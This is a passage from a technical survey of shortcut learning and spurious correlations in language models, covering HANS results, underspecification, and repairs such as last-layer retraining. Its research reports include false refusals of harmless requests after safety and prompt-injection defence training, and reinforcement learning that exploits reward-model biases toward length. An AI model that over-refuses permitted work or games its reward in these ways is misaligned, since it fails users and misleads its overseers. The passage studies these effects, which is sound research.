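The second premise is nearly always true of a test set made by a random split. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) therefore proposes comparing inference models' SNLI scores with the score of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis (61.6% for ELECTRA, a small model) rather than with random guessing (33.3%).

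The third premise depends on what users enter, so it can be false. A change of subject or style may leave the correlation as strong as before, and relying on it then does little harm to accuracy. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets, including those used as out-of-distribution tests, often share shortcuts. Some of these tests gave a worse estimate of robustness to shortcuts than a simple in-distribution test did.

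The formula also holds only if nothing changes except the mix of cases. New inputs may be harder in other ways, and a model's accuracy on conflict cases varies with the construction, as BERT's did on HANS.

### One hundred models with the same test score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the new classification layer.

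On held-out MultiNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. Their accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow varied far more:

| Pairs that don't follow | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object exchanged | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
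| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All five kinds of overlap pair | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The original HANS study's figure of 0% for swapped subjects and objects is therefore at the bottom of the range. Even the best run, at 55%, was only just above chance.

If 30% of deployed inputs were conflict cases and accuracy on the agreeing cases were 98%, a model that got 5% of the conflict cases right would score about 70% overall, and one that got 55% right would score about 85%. A developer could not have told from the MultiNLI scores which of the two models she had.

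McCoy and colleagues think the loss has many local minima that are about equally good, so small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that covers more constructions.

The difference between the runs is visible inside the networks. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten models with the best scores and the ten with the worst scores on the HANS overlap pairs. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the combination on MultiNLI. Joining two models from the same group reduced accuracy almost not at all, whatever the depth of the join. Joining models from different groups also reduced it little if the join was early, but accuracy dropped noticeably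 once more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first model. The two groups seem to build similar features in most of the network and to use them differently near the end. The test needs only ordinary MultiNLI data, but the researchers had already sorted the models by HANS score, so they did not show that it can find unreliable models without a challenge set.

### Underspecification

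The general name for this problem is underspecification, the subject of a 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce several models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a simple training set of 200 items, each with two numbers and an answer, such as 15 and 19 with the answer 17. Adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second gives the correct answer for every item. For 17 and 5, however, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first rule's answer on 65.3% of test items where the two rules give different answers, and the second rule's on 34.7%.

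MultiNLI isn't ambiguous in this strict sense, but its counterexamples to word overlap are so rare that in practice the effect is similar.

Underspecified training data leave open whether a model will rely on a surface feature. The relative extractability or strength of the features may then indicate which choice is likely. In the study of feature strength, retraining sometimes changed which of two similarly strong features a model used. The 100 BERT runs may fit this pattern. If syntax and overlap were about equally strong on the overlap pairs, we would expect results to vary widely between runs on those pairs and only slightly on the subsequence pairs, where nearly every run followed the heuristic. Nobody measured the strengths of these features, so this is a guess.

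Developers cannot assume that a robustness result for one trained model will hold after retraining. Even with the same data and settings, retraining can produce a model that scores the same on the standard test but much worse on conflict cases.

### HANS after BERT

Later models do better on HANS, but the improvement depends on how they are prompted. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2023 with four kinds of prompt. Some included three solved examples from MultiNLI, and some included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the average accuracy over the three kinds of HANS pair in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

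| Model | Question only | Three examples | Step by step | Examples and step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 23.8% | 57.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 43.1% | 2.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 37.3% | 56.0% | 40.7% | 38.2% |

Adding three ordinary examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 answer "entailment" for most of these pairs. It also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MultiNLI from 56.7% to 61.7%, so a developer who tuned the prompt on MultiNLI would have chosen the version that did much worse on conflict cases.

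Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts and that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces the problem. The evidence that larger models are more prone to shortcuts is weak. With examples in the prompt, the smaller Llama 2 scored only 40% on MultiNLI, which has three labels, so it could barely do the task, and GPT-4 did best. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, it made little difference on average. For GPT-4, it raised accuracy on constituent pairs from 80% to 94% but lowered it on subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

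GPT-4 did worse on a different test that added a true but irrelevant statement, such as "and green is not red", to each hypothesis. Its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Reliance on negation words could explain the drop, but a very literal reader might also choose "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention colours.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS without fine-tuning, compared with 84% and 52% for a fine-tuned BERT. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so GPT-4o must have got at least about 64% of the non-entailments right.

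They also gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning, including who did what to whom. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. According to their analysis, the diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which made GPT-4o answer "doesn't follow" more often. This corrects many errors on HANS, where most errors come from wrongly answering "follows", but it doesn't improve the model's grasp of the sentences. A higher score on a challenge set can therefore come from a new bias that happens to suit the set.

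Fine-tuning larger models on MultiNLI brings back much of the old pattern. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models from 2024 on a small part of the dataset:

| Fine-tuned model | MultiNLI | HANS, hypothesis follows | HANS, hypothesis doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (average of the 100 runs) | 84% | 98% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

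The two newer models have more than sixty times as many weights as BERT and do better on the conflict cases, but both still score below chance. Their MultiNLI scores may have been computed with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, which would make the scores somewhat higher.

There seem to be no published HANS scores for the leading reasoning models of late 2026. These models would probably do very well on the simple sentences in HANS, but we couldn't infer from that how a smaller model fine-tuned on a company's own data behaves.

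Word overlap also correlates with higher scores on less artificial text. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compared inference pairs that contain metaphors with paraphrased versions of the same pairs. Models mostly did better on the originals, whose premises and hypotheses shared more text, and worse on longer sentences. The paraphrases may also be harder for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than HANS that models rely on word overlap.

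### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A less obvious surface feature is the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, which Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a syntactic template in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. If questions about geography usually have one template and questions about food another, a model could learn to associate the template with the subject and rely less on the words. Their example is a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

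To test this, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as a city and its country or a work and its genre, and gave each type of fact its own template. A sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples and tested them on completing the sentences. The table shows accuracy with the usual template for each type of fact and with a template from another domain, such as a country fact in a genre sentence.

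| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

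Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the familiar wording came from the wrong domain, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their antonyms had little effect as long as the sentence kept the usual template. So the models' predictions depended little on the relationship these sentences described.

The results for random words fit the explanation less well. These prompts keep the parts of speech, so a model that relied only on the template should have done well on them, but accuracy was at most 24% in the usual domain. The models probably relied on something more than the sequence of parts of speech, such as a familiar and fluent sentence frame.

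The design also makes the template more useful than it would normally be. Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a vague statement that two things are related, to avoid giving away the domain. The template is therefore one of the few clues to whether the missing word is a country or a genre. The experiment shows that a model can learn the association and that a larger model learns it too. It provides less evidence about whether a model would follow the template when the wording clearly points to a different answer.

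They then tested models they hadn't trained, using tasks and templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for fine-tuning. For each example, they tried all the templates and treated those that gave a correct answer as the example's own domain and the rest as other domains. They replaced some of the words with synonyms and tested again.

| Model | Sentiment: own → other domains | Inference: own → other domains |
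| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

These drops are hard to interpret. The researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had succeeded with them, so one would expect lower scores in the second group after a slight rewording, even if the model were only sensitive to phrasing in general. The sentiment scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick are all multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth, which suggests that each score is based on fewer than ten results.

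Shaib and colleagues list Llama 4 Maverick among the affected models in their abstract, but when discussing the results they interpret its flat inference scores as a sign of memorised associations instead. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2 was trained on it, so its result is the most useful of the four. They didn't test any reasoning models. They also found that the sentence pattern of a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it.

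### Clinical notes

Changing a single irrelevant word in a medical text can change a model's answer. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they considered the patient's gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. They asked each question twice, changing only the gender word. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and for diabetes it was 35.1%.

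Since the medical evidence was the same, at least one answer in each changed pair must be wrong. Some of the changes may reflect a general sensitivity to wording, which one could estimate by changing an equally irrelevant word unrelated to gender. The researchers used the model without fine-tuning it, so the experiment doesn't show where the association came from.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues controls the source. They fine-tuned the same model to choose among five diagnoses for synthetic patient histories, some of which suggested a diagnosis early on. In training, the suggestion was right 70% of the time. On new histories, the model scored 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one.

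Relying on the suggestion was reasonable during training, because the suggestion was right slightly more often than the model was without it. The harm came when the suggestion's accuracy changed, as the third premise describes. A hospital might cause such a change by having less experienced staff write the first impression.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which often contain words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability" that security engineers also use in legitimate work. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked this problem during reinforcement learning on safety data. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the model's safe behaviour came to depend more on the formatting that marks a chat. From step 40 to about step 100, the reward was close to its maximum, but refusals of harmless requests kept increasing.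 The researchers infer that the model was now relying on alarming words. After about step 100, the training signal became very weak, which they compare to gradient starvation.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, measured false refusals in models further trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The test texts were harmless technical documents containing phrases such as "bypass certificate validation in development environments". Llama-3-8B refused none of them before this training. It refused 24.6% after one kind of defence training and 70.5% after another.

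Such refusals aren't an unavoidable cost of the training. Meta's own defence-trained version of the slightly newer Llama 3.1 refused 0.2% of harmless texts, compared with 0.6% before training. (The first test had only 61 harmless texts, so percentages this small must come from a larger set, and the comparison is only rough.)

### Reward models and features that training can exploit

Suppose the people whose comparisons train a reward model tend to prefer longer answers because these are often more thorough, or answers with headings and lists because these are often better organised. Length and formatting would then predict which answer people prefer without making that answer better. A reward model that relied on them could still do well on held-out comparisons, because the same correlation holds there.

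Reinforcement learning would then create the conflict cases. If adding words raises the score and adding substance is harder, training will tend to produce long answers with little in them, which were rare in the original comparisons. The third premise is more secure here than for an ordinary classifier, because training shifts the inputs toward those the reward model scores too highly. The study of feature strength gives some reason to expect the first premise to hold too, since its reward models also followed the stronger of two clearly unequal features. It didn't measure how much length or formatting affects companies' reward models.

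### Does a better test score mean a more robust model?

One could object that this overstates the importance of unusual inputs, because models that do better on standard tests usually do better elsewhere too. The five models that Tu and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on MultiNLI and HANS. If this is typical, developers could mostly rely on accuracy on standard tests and wait for larger models.

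The objection has some force when the choice is between very different models, but little when it is among versions of one model. The 100 BERT runs differed by 1.2 points on MultiNLI and by 50 points on the overlap conflict cases. With GPT-3.5, the prompt that was better on MultiNLI was much worse on HANS. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues found in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that fine-tuning large models for natural language inference improved their in-distribution accuracy but greatly reduced it on other datasets.

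Standard and out-of-distribution scores may also appear to agree partly because the datasets share shortcuts. The result depends on the choice of out-of-distribution test set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found large differences between these test sets and recommends using several.

The evidence that scale helps is stronger. *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Stacey and colleagues, fine-tuned closed-source models on 10,000 examples. These models did about as well as BERT-type models in-distribution and substantially better out of distribution. But scale didn't help OLMo-2 with templates from other domains, and in the study of feature strength, lying and sycophancy remained weak features even in a much larger model.

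The strongest current models still make some elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in 136 groups of four, with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, and the same five models averaged 85.8%.

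Accuracy over a group of 16 answers is lower than single-try accuracy partly because one wrong answer is enough to fail the group. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of groups. It did so in 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Single-try accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who uses a model once, but a system that handles similar inputs all day needs to be consistently right.

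Among the top 12 models, most question groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly answered the other three correctly. Small differences between questions that people find equally easy can therefore greatly affect whether a model answers correctly. But the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

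Most of the errors have little to do with surface features of text. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors are the closest match to reliance on a spurious feature, and they make up less than 1% of all answers in the test, averaged over strong and weak models.

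## Changing which feature a model relies on

A fine-tuned model may follow a surface feature because its internal vectors don't contain the target feature in a usable form, or because the decision rule built on those vectors gives the target feature too little weight. Attempts at repair help distinguish these causes, because some change only the decision rule and others change the whole network.

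### Retraining the last layer

The simplest repair leaves the representation alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, carry it out in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on the full training set in the ordinary way, spurious correlation included.
2. Sort a separate set of labelled examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
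3. Discard the network's classification layer, run the balanced examples through the rest of the network, and save the vectors.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to these vectors, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The new classifier replaces the old layer and is in effect a probe for the label, trained on data where the spurious feature doesn't help predict it. The layers below stay frozen, so any improvement must come from information their vectors already contained.

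In these experiments on MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the hypothesis. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the dataset in which 76% of the 14,671 training pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest held-out group, entailed pairs with a negation word, has 613 pairs, so a balanced set of all six groups has 3,678, compared with about 206,000 for the original training.

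The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 82.8% to 82.1%.

Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether more elaborate training methods produce better representations. The main method was group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss and needs group labels for the whole training set. After training with each method, they retrained the last layer on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, where toxic comments more often mention a religion, gender or similar category. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy before and after they retrained the last layer.

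| Training method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5% → 72.6% | 61.0% → 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 70.1% → 71.8% | 70.6% → 80.2% |
| Group DRO, stopped at its best point | 73.5% → 73.3% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

The methods differ by 6 points on MultiNLI and 19 on CivilComments before their last layers are retrained, and by 1.5 and 3 points afterwards. Group DRO seems to have helped mainly by weighting the features better, and retraining the last layer of an ordinary model achieves most of the same improvement.

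### How much the representation matters

The decision rule accounts for much of the problem, but the representation still sets a limit. Izmailov and colleagues trained new last layers on four pre-trained models, both before and after fine-tuning the models on MultiNLI.

| Worst-group accuracy of the new layer | BERT-base | BERT-large | DeBERTa-base | DeBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
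| Target, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| Target, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation word, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation word, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so a linear classifier could barely recover the label from BERT's original vectors. Fine-tuning made both the label and the negation word much easier to decode. The choice of pre-trained model mattered more than replacing the last layer. DeBERTa-large scored 81.2% on its worst group with its original last layer, compared with 73.8% for BERT-base with a new one.

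"Target" in the table means the correct label, which a classifier can predict without detecting entailment. In the balanced set, negation words no longer correlate with the label, but word overlap is still correlated with entailment. The new layer may therefore rely partly on overlap, which a test on HANS would reveal but worst-group accuracy wouldn't.

When the target is hard to learn and the training data has no counterexamples, the target can also be missing from the representation, so fixing the decision rule isn't enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with a digit in the top half and another image in the bottom half. When the bottom image was a harder object, such as a car or truck, and the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the object almost as well as a network trained on the object alone. When the digit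 matched in every training image, the networks scored 0% on mismatched images. A new last layer could still recover the bottom image well if that image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

### When a repair makes the spurious feature easier to extract

Other repairs retrain the whole network and try to make it pay less attention to examples that a shortcut already solves. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied several of these. All use a second, weak model that captures the bias, either because it receives only features such as word overlap or because it is too small to learn much else. In one method, debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is

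$$-(1 - p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_m$$

where $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example that the weak model gets right with 95% confidence has a weight of 0.0025, and one where it gives the correct label only 10% has a weight of 0.81. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

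After training, Mendelson and Belinkov froze the main model and trained a linear probe on its vectors to tell whether all the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. They did the same for the subsequence heuristic. They report compression, which is the codelength without the vectors divided by the codelength with them, so a higher number means the feature is easier to extract. The accuracies are for HANS pairs in which the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

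| BERT on MultiNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, weak model given overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

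Increasing compression from 3.2 to 4.9 shortens the codelength of the overlap probe's 18,542 training labels from about 5,800 bits to about 3,800. Strengthening the debiasing by raising $\gamma$ also increased compression.

The pattern has exceptions. Robustness and compression correlated positively in six of seven combinations of bias and dataset (0.29 to 0.76), but negatively for negation words on MultiNLI (−0.26). Each comparison included only six to eight models. Two models trained on SNLI improved on HANS even though overlap was no easier to extract from them than from a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

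These results are compatible with those from last-layer retraining, because a probe and an output layer can use the same vector differently. Suppose the vector is $(2t, 3s)$, where the target $t$ and the surface feature $s$ are each +1 or −1. An output layer with weights $(1, 1)$ computes $2t + 3s$, which follows $s$ whenever $t$ and $s$ disagree. With weights $(1, 0)$, it computes $2t$ and always follows the target. A probe can recover $s$ from the vector equally well in both cases. Last-layer retraining changes only the output layer's weights, so the codelength of the spurious feature in those vectors stays the same however much the model's behaviour improves.

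That explains why the spurious feature can remain extractable, but not why it becomes more so. One possibility is that a model has to detect overlap in order to treat overlapping pairs differently. The product of experts, another of the debiasing methods, adds the two models' log-probabilities during training:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\log p_b + \log p_m)$$

If the weak model predicts entailment too often for overlapping pairs, the main model can compensate by predicting it less often for those pairs. That correction remains after the developer removes the weak model. In a comparison by Min and colleagues, a related method raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 77% but lowered it on entailed ones from 96% to 68%. Overcorrection would have this effect, but a general loss of confidence could too.

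Finding a spurious feature with a probe after a repair is therefore not evidence that the repair failed. The new codelengths also can't be used in the ratio $R$ to predict the model's behaviour, because $R$ requires codelengths from fine-tuning. Finding out whether a repair worked requires testing behaviour on both agreeing and conflict cases. The probe result does matter if someone plans to reuse the vectors, because a new classifier trained on them with biased data would learn the shortcut more easily than it would have before the repair.

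### Adding examples to the training data

A developer can also supply the missing counterexamples. Min and colleagues did this to test two competing hypotheses. Under the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT has the necessary syntax but fails to apply it, so a few examples of one construction should improve others too. If BERT's pre-trained representations instead lack some of that syntax, as the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis holds, it should need many examples of each construction.

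Their best method took a hypothesis from MultiNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", used a program to swap its subject and object, and paired the original with the result, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled all such pairs as not entailed. (Some labels were wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does entail "the seller met the buyer".) They added 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs to MultiNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size.

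| HANS pairs | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object exchanged | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passive, doesn't follow | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence pairs that don't follow | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs that don't follow | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
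| Overlap pairs that do follow | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so BERT learned something from the syntax of the swapped pairs. BERT also improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which the added pairs weren't designed to teach, and this supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

The improvement carried over poorly to the other two heuristics, and BERT became worse at recognising valid inferences. Its accuracy on HANS as a whole rose only from 57% to 62%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of passives may be inadequate.

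The passives also suggest that BERT may have learned a rule about noun order instead of syntax. With 1,215 added pairs, it accepted the correct reading of a passive 67% of the time ("The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors"). It accepted the reversed reading 87% of the time ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers"). Rejecting hypotheses whose nouns come in a different order from the premise would produce this result, but it can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell on some valid pairs that keep the order.

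Counterfactual examples apply the same idea more broadly. An editor makes a small change to a text so that its correct label changes, as when Eisenstein replaces "amazing" with "greasy". The unedited words then occur with both labels. Kaushik and colleagues, cited by Izmailov and colleagues, built such sets for sentiment and inference and found that adding them to the original data reduced reliance on spurious correlations. The choice of edits limits which cues such a set can address, since an editor who changes only adjectives would leave other cues in place.

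### Fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also cause the problem by changing a representation that was adequate before. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a model with one linear feature layer and one output layer.

In a small example with made-up numbers, the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The pre-trained feature is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which is right except for its scale. The new output weight $v$ starts at 0, and $x_2 = 0$ in all the training examples.

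If training changes only $v$, it settles at 2, and the output is correct for every input. If training changes the feature as well, the coefficient of $x_1$ grows, but that of $x_2$ receives no gradient because $x_2$ is always 0. Gradient descent with small steps ends with $v \approx 0.94$ and the feature $1.06x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so the output is

$$x_1 + 0.47x_2$$

This is perfect on the training data but less than half right for $x_2$. The damage happens because the output weight starts out wrong and the feature changes to compensate. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the output layer first, then the whole network. In the example, $v$ would start at 2, where the error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

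They tested this with pre-trained image networks on ten out-of-distribution test sets:

| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The theory requires good pre-trained features and test data far from the training data. With a weaker pre-trained network, training the whole network did better than training only the output layer, even out of distribution (71% against 66% on one dataset). BERT on MultiNLI looks more like this weaker network, since a linear classifier on its original vectors was barely better than guessing. The image results are therefore a poor guide to how BERT-type classifiers would respond.

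There is related evidence from text. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, turned inference into the blank-filling exercise that RoBERTa-large knows from pre-training. The model reads the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis, and "yes", "maybe" or "no" in the blank stands for a label. This needs no new output layer, so the model can answer before any fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on 512 examples per label, with and without a penalty for moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pre-trained values $\theta_i^*$:

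$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. Scramble is the set of overlapping comparative sentences that McCoy and colleagues had also used to test BERT.

| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
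| Fine-tuned with the prompt | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| The same, with the penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned with a new output layer | 81.4% | 52.6% | 86.5% | 49.8% |

Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS fell below 10% as the number of training examples grew. The penalty recovered much of the lost HANS accuracy and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Freezing the lowest 18 layers preserved HANS accuracy slightly better, but it reduced MultiNLI accuracy by almost 8 points and worsened performance on Scramble.

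Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pre-training. But before fine-tuning, the prompted model got only half of MultiNLI right, so its HANS score is better evidence that it hadn't adopted the overlap rule than that it had mastered syntax. The small training sets also matter, because at MultiNLI's rate of about one counterexample in 1,500 pairs, a set of 1,536 examples would contain about one counterexample. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on all of MultiNLI for 20 passes and reached 77.1% on HANS, so fine-tuning doesn't always push a model towards the shortcut.

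### What repairs cost

Last-layer retraining barely lowered overall accuracy on MultiNLI but lowered it considerably on CivilComments. Kirichenko and colleagues, who divided the comments into finer groups than the later study did, used it to raise BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The error rate on a typical mix of comments therefore rose by more than half.

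Some of the loss is what one would expect when a model gives up a cue that usually works. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even when the spurious feature adds no information. In their example, the correct output is $2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. A model that fits it with the smallest possible weights learns $2z_1$ and ignores $z_2$. Now add a spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The smallest weights that fit are 1 for $z_1$ and 1 for $s$, which gives

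$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

If $\alpha = 2$, the model is now exactly right about a feature that never varied in training, and removing $s$ would make the model worse. If $\alpha = -2$, removing $s$ would help. We can't tell these cases apart from the correlation between $s$ and the label in the training data.

They also removed words such as "gay", "black" and "Muslim" from a toxic-comment classifier, a simple word-count model trained on 500 comments. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it changed much more on comments that had contained "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless ones and falling by 40 on toxic ones. Part of the lost accuracy was not a real loss, because annotators had labelled some comments toxic merely for calling someone gay.

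Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. If a model uses two cues to predict the label and fits the data with the smallest possible weights, removing one cue increases the weight on the other. In an example by Khani and Liang, the remaining cue's weight rises from 2/3 to 1.

All this requires the developer to know the spurious feature and be able to label examples for it. A word list is enough for negation, but other features may need human annotators, and developers can't balance a dataset for a cue they haven't noticed. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost all competing methods also need some group labels, at least to choose their settings. They describe a later variant of their method that reduces this need by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*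 (2024) also aims to do without group labels.

### Repairing a large language model without retraining it

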